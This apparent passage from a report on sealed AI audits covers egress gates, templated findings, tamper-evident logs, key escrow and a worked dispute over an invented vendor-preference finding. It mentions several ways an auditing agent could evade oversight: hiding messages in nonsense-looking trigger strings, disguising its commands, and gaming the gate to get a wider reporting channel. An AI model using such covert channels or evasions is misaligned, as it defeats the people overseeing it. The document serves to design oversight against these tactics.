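Trigger prompts are especially good places to hide a message, because a trigger found using gradients may look like nonsense, as an encrypted message does. The gate could test whether the string triggers the fault, then remove one piece at a time and release the shortest version that still works. This would strip out anything that was there only to carry a message, although the agent could still send information through its choice among several working triggers.

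### Findings that no template foresaw

These protections conflict with the reason for using an agent, because a narrow format discards findings that nobody thought to ask about. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI gave the investigators seven specific questions. A form based on an ordinary hacking incident might have had blanks for the target and the method, but it would hardly have had one for agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators also found agents disguising the commands they ran, which nobody would have expected.

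The investigators' understanding also changed as they worked. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents kept using, was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. After they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set. A single short answer would have left the early misunderstanding uncorrected and given OpenAI no reason to look for more data.

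One way to reveal less is to release a narrow answer first and a wider one only if the first is positive. In the earlier calculation, 87 of 1,000 audits raised an alarm. If only those audits released a 6,000-character report, the average release would fall from 48,000 bits to about 4,200. The developers of the other 913 models would give away one bit each.

A dishonest agent could always answer "yes" to get the wider channel, so the second release should depend on something the agent doesn't control. The gate could accept a longer report only if the result of a test that fits one of the signed templates passed an agreed threshold. The overseer also gets nothing extra when the agent misses a flaw, which on the same assumptions happened with 58 of the 100 flawed models. Releasing a few randomly chosen reports from clean audits would at least show how thoroughly the agent had looked.

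A flaw that fits no template would never get that far. If the agent reported only that it had found something outside the templates, the enclave would keep its memory until the parties decided what to do. The overseer could then ask yes/no questions, with the developer watching. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so questions such as "Does it depend on who the user is?" and "Does money change hands?" might get close to Kestrel. The parties could write a new template from the answers and have the enclave run it. This would be slow, and it would rely more on the overseer's imagination than a full report would.

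The parties can also give different readers different versions of the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* envisages auditors who see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A sealed audit could also produce such conclusions, with far less exposure, because a neutral reader would see one report and never the model. A developer that refuses to admit an inspector for a month might agree to let a neutral reader see a two-page report.

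The developer could receive the longest version because the secrets about the model are its own, as with METR's private reports to companies. But a full account of the investigation would reveal the overseer's secret test questions, which Google DeepMind (2026) compares to letting students see an exam beforehand. The gate therefore needs a second set of rules for what goes to the developer. These could allow a description of the fault and new examples of it, but not the original prompts.

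A company and its own regulator could probably accept a filled-in template as the first release, followed by a short report to a neutral reader after a confirmed alarm. The company would risk the reader leaking an idea, but it could sue if that happened. Rival states have no such remedy, and for them one leaked method might matter more than the audit. They would probably have to stop at the template, even though the agent may sometimes be able to report only that it found something that doesn't fit the template.

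## How a finding is contested: sealed logs and escrowed evidence

Suppose the developer thinks the Kestrel finding is wrong. No person watched the agent reach it, and the enclave has erased the agent's memory. The overseer can't defend the finding, because it never saw the evidence. It couldn't defend a clean report either, since it couldn't tell whether the agent had searched carefully or given up early. Both sides need a record that can settle such a dispute, but neither wants the other to read it freely.

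### What the sealed log records

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes software that saves an agent's run as a package of files covering its model calls, tool calls, file and network activity, human approvals and software versions. An audit's log would need to include:

- every prompt the agent sent to the target model, and every reply;
- every use of a tool, with its settings, such as the layer it read or how strongly it steered;
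- the programs the agent wrote, and their results;
- the random seeds, and which requests the GPUs processed together;
- the fingerprints of the target, the auditing model and the scaffold;
- every draft that the egress gate blocked.

Activations would take up too much space, but the log can record the prompt and layer so the enclave can recompute them.

A separate program has to record what the agent does, because an agent that kept its own log could leave things out. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software drops entries when its storage fills up, so that recording never slows the agent. An audit should pause the agent instead, since a missing entry might be the one in dispute. In ten test scenarios, the software recorded every expected model call and every call through a standard tool interface, but it captured on average only about 65% of the evidence streams that the scenarios called for.

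A record can mislead even if no one has tampered with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company whose tool stopped reading web pages at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses it had saved exactly that much, so the hashes correctly identified copies that were probably incomplete. Each log entry should therefore record whether the reading finished and what it left out.

### Making changes visible

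In *Agentic Witnessing*, the agent and the audited party's computer each keep a running hash of their exchange:

*H*ᵢ = Hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the agent's request and *a*ᵢ is the result. The first hash, *H*₀, covers the session's terms and the hash of every file the audited party supplied. Both sides sign the running hash as they go. If someone later alters entry 300, its hash changes, and so does every later hash, including the final one that both sides signed.

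Checking a single entry this way means recomputing the chain from that entry onwards, which would expose the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, it is

root = Hash(Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), Hash(*h*₃, *h*₄))

Someone can prove that the third entry belongs to the log by revealing that entry, *h*₄ and Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), which let anyone recompute the root. If each of 20 runs took 781 turns, the log would have 15,620 entries, but the proof for one entry would need only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) notes that a similar public log already protects billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

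A hash of a short entry could still reveal a secret. If the entry gave the target's number of layers, a reader could hash the entry with each plausible number until one matched. The recording program can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it. The agent must not choose the random numbers, or it could try different ones until the published root encoded a few secret bits.

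The enclave signs the root and releases it with the finding, and an outside timestamping service dates it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an organisation runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. A dishonest operator could also show the overseer one log and a court another. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design guards against this by having independent witnesses sign each root. The design can't stop whoever holds the signing key from signing a false record, and no later check would detect that the record was false. An enclave can create the key itself, so that no person holds it. But a developer with a stolen attestation key could forge both the log and the audit.

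### Who can open the log

*Agentic Witnessing* encrypts the full record with the audited developer's key, so the overseer receives a copy it can't read. A wrongly accused developer could open the record in court to defend itself, but an overseer who doubted a clean report would need the developer's help to read it. Giving the overseer the key would reveal the developer's secrets.

The parties can split the log's key among the developer, the overseer and a neutral body, so that any two of them can open the log. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 42 and the line rises by 10 at each step. The developer gets the height at step 1 (52), the overseer the height at step 2 (62) and the neutral body the height at step 3 (72). Any two of them can draw the line and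 read off 42. One alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the size of a share gives no hint either.

The neutral body decides every contested request, because it can join either side against the other. If two holders combined their shares on an ordinary computer, they could read the whole log. They should instead send the shares to an enclave running an agreed program, which reads the log, releases the agreed answer and erases the key. Software customers have long used a simpler kind of escrow, in which a neutral agent holds a vendor's source code and releases it if, for example, the vendor goes out of business.

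### A dispute over Kestrel

The signed record is enough to settle some objections. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An enclave signs a bundle containing the time, the score, the fingerprint of the model and its scoring rules, and hashes of the application and of the text the model read. An appeals board can then check whether the approved model scored the document that the applicant submitted and whether anyone changed the score afterwards, but the bundle can't show whether the score was fair.

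In the invented audit, the fingerprints match, so the developer has to contest the finding itself. According to the released template, the target put one vendor first in 136 of 200 answers to users who control a budget and in 62 of 200 answers to other users. The developer receives these results with some new examples and has 30 days to object.

The developer first objects that the agent tested the model without the standing instructions that customers' copies receive. The enclave repeats the test with those instructions and 400 new comparisons. The gap between the two groups was originally 37 percentage points. If the preference is unchanged, the gap will still vary by chance, but it should fall between 24 and 50 points in about 95% of repeats. The repeat gives 33 points, so the preference doesn't depend on the instructions being absent.

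The developer then asks whether the agent was steering the model while collecting the answers, as it had earlier in the same run. A short program answers this without anyone having to read the log. It checks the settings recorded with the 400 original comparisons and releases only the word "no".

Finally, the developer says the agent worded its prompts to favour Kestrel. The developer can't read the prompts, because the agent built them from the overseer's secret test material. The neutral body and the developer agree to let a cleared expert read the 400 prompts and nothing else, and the Merkle tree lets the expert confirm they came from the log. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees evidence that the affected party may not see.

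The expert reports that 30 of the prompts from budget-holders asked for a feature that only Kestrel offers, and that the target chose Kestrel in 24 of them. Without those prompts the count is 112 of 170, or 66%, so the tribunal upholds the finding with a corrected figure. A person has to make that decision. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol lets AI systems gather evidence, but the audit's opinion must be signed by a named human with the authority to withhold it.

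Young, Teske and Thornton, in *GaleStorm*, set out a more formal process for medical bills and digital payments. They sort evidence into four tiers, from a summary to the raw data. A party that wants to see a deeper tier must give its reasons to an independent evaluator, who may grant a proof of one fact instead of the data behind it. The party also pays a deposit, which rises with each tier, and loses it if the challenge fails. Young and colleagues left a full evaluation for later. Deposits would deter a small firm from using challenges to seek out secrets much more than they would deter a large AI company, and they could stop a public body with a tight budget from making a reasonable challenge.

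### When a re-run gives a different answer

If the developer had asked the agent to repeat the whole investigation, the parties would have learned very little. The agent noticed Kestrel in only one of the original 20 runs, so it would probably find nothing in a new run even if the preference were real.

The same agent often behaves differently when it repeats a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on a standard set of programming problems. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences led to entirely different strategies. Scores were up to 24.9 percentage points higher when a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded than when every attempt had to succeed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability also depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model is.

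Short answers can change too. *Agentic Witnessing* tested its system on the code behind 21 published papers, first with the right paper and then with an unrelated one. Three of the questions concerned only the code, so changing the paper should not have mattered, but 18 of the 63 answers changed. The questions were vague, such as whether an average programmer would call the code production quality, and many of the changed verdicts seem to have been borderline. A yes/no finding could therefore be reversed on appeal even if nobody cheated. A count with an agreed margin for chance, as in the Kestrel repeat, is much easier to defend.

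Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes four ways of replaying a run, which would settle different questions in an audit.

| Replay | What runs | What it could settle in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Nothing, because someone reads the record | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Mocked | The agent's code, with the model's recorded replies | Whether the scaffold followed the agreed rules |
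| Exact | Everything, with the same weights and software | Whether the log is genuine |
| Semantic | Everything, possibly with a different model | Whether another auditor would reach a similar conclusion |

The mocked replay made no live model calls in ten test scenarios, but only two of the ten workloads that used tools finished. The software had stored the model's replies but sent the tool calls to live tools. In an audit, the target model is one of the agent's tools, so the replay would also need the target's recorded replies.

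An exact replay is difficult even with a fixed random seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with identical seeds, and some still diverged at isolated points. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause, citing work at Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation has a negligible effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

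A logged run is easier to reproduce in an enclave because no outside customers share its GPUs. The log can record which requests ran together, and the replay can group them the same way. If the replayed text still differs from the log, the parties can look at the first word that changed. A swap between two almost equally likely words is probably noise, but a recorded word to which the target assigns almost no probability suggests that someone altered the log or the model.

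### Appeals inside the enclave

In the auditor-in-a-box design, the accused party is responsible for clearing itself. The rationale is that if an accusation is wrong, evidence must exist to disprove it, and the accused has the strongest motive to find that evidence. The accused has a fixed time to submit more context or propose a new question whose answer would explain the suspicious result. A model in the enclave judges the submission under prompts that both sides have signed. These rules prevent the accused from using an appeal to send data out and the accuser from widening the search.

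A dishonest party could keep submitting slightly different evidence until the model accepted it. The enclave therefore writes every rejected query and every appeal, successful or not, to a public ledger that nobody can edit. It gives each successful appeal a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The ledger would show an occasional correction for an honest party and a string of failures for one hunting for a loophole.

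Repeating a test can get a correct finding dropped even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the real gap in the Kestrel test were 12 points, and the parties had agreed to drop the finding if a repeat showed less than 10. Each repeat would have about a one-in-three chance of clearing the developer, and the chance that at least one of five repeats would do so is more than 85%. The ledger would reveal the other attempts, and the parties could also pool the results of every repeat.

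The ledger can't record attempts made elsewhere, such as rehearsals on a private copy of the open-weight model. A party that had rehearsed might need only one appeal, so its ledger would look the same as an honest party's. Competitors would also learn from a public ledger that a developer had been accused, so the parties to an audit might show the ledger only to each other and the neutral body, and publish just its root.

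The designers say this process can resolve basically any dispute. That is plausible for a narrow question about a document, such as whether a customer's chat broke a stated rule, because one missing fact can explain a mistaken finding. An accusation that a model has a hidden objective is harder to answer, because no document can prove that it has none. The developer chooses which evidence to submit, so the tribunal should give that evidence limited weight. If the model that made the accusation also judges the appeal, it may misread the new evidence in the same way. Having a different model judge the appeal would help less than expected, since Kohli found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

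### When the disputed result is clean

The process depends on an accused party with a motive to appeal, and a clean report accuses no one. The overseer may doubt such a report but has no evidence against it. The designers suggest making the auditing agent quicker to raise an alarm, since appeals can remove the false ones. This would reveal suspicions that the agent would otherwise have dismissed, but not flaws that it never noticed.

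The overseer could instead put agreed questions to the log, such as:

- How many turns did the agent spend on each agreed subject?
- Did it refuse a test or run out of budget?
- Did it read any text that seemed to be written for an auditor?
- Did it record a suspicion and then drop it?

A short program could answer the first two questions. The others would need a model to read the log, and text planted for the agent could mislead that model too. If the agent had spent three of its 781 turns on purchasing decisions, the overseer would have good grounds for a new audit on that subject.

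The neutral body could also re-audit a random sample of the models that received clean reports. On the earlier assumptions, 58 of every 913 clean reports are wrong, so re-auditing 91 of those models would cover about six flawed ones. A fresh investigation with a 42% detection rate would catch at most two or three of them, since it would tend to miss the same flaws as the first. These checks would also need permanent funding. In a simulation by Young and colleagues, challengers who earned money only from the fraud they caught left when fraud fell, and the fraud came back.

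### Erasing the record or keeping it

The sealed log would preserve secrets that wiping the agent's memory was meant to destroy, and it would be far easier to steal than the model's weights. At 2,000 characters per turn, 20 runs of 781 turns each would fill about 31 megabytes, compared with two terabytes for the weights. The log would also contain whatever the agent found most interesting about the model.

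The parties can remove some secrets before they seal the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software deletes passwords and similar credentials, and signs a statement of what it deleted. After repairs, it caught all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless decoys alone. A trade secret explained in an ordinary sentence is harder to remove because it has no fixed pattern to search for.

Another option is to keep only the prompts, seeds and settings, with a hash of each reply, and have the enclave regenerate the replies if there is a dispute. Most of the developer's secrets would then stay in the weights. But a hash can't distinguish a reply with one changed word from an invented one, so this works only if replay reproduces every reply exactly. Alternatively, the parties could keep the full text of the tests that support a finding and hashes of everything else. This would suit a developer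 contesting an accusation, but it would be much less useful to an overseer who doubts a clean report and would most want to read the leads the agent abandoned.

The parties could also set a date for erasing the log, perhaps when the developer withdraws the model or the finding expires. They would erase it by destroying the key, which would require at least two of the three holders to delete their shares. No holder could prove that it hadn't kept a copy. If a flaw came to light two years later, nobody could find out whether the agent had seen it and dismissed it.

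A regulator could reasonably ask a company to keep the log for as long as the model is in use. Rival states might allow only a short appeal period and insist that the log never leave the guarded room where the audit took place. After the appeal period, either side could still contest a measurement by repeating it, if the developer had kept the weights that match its published hash.
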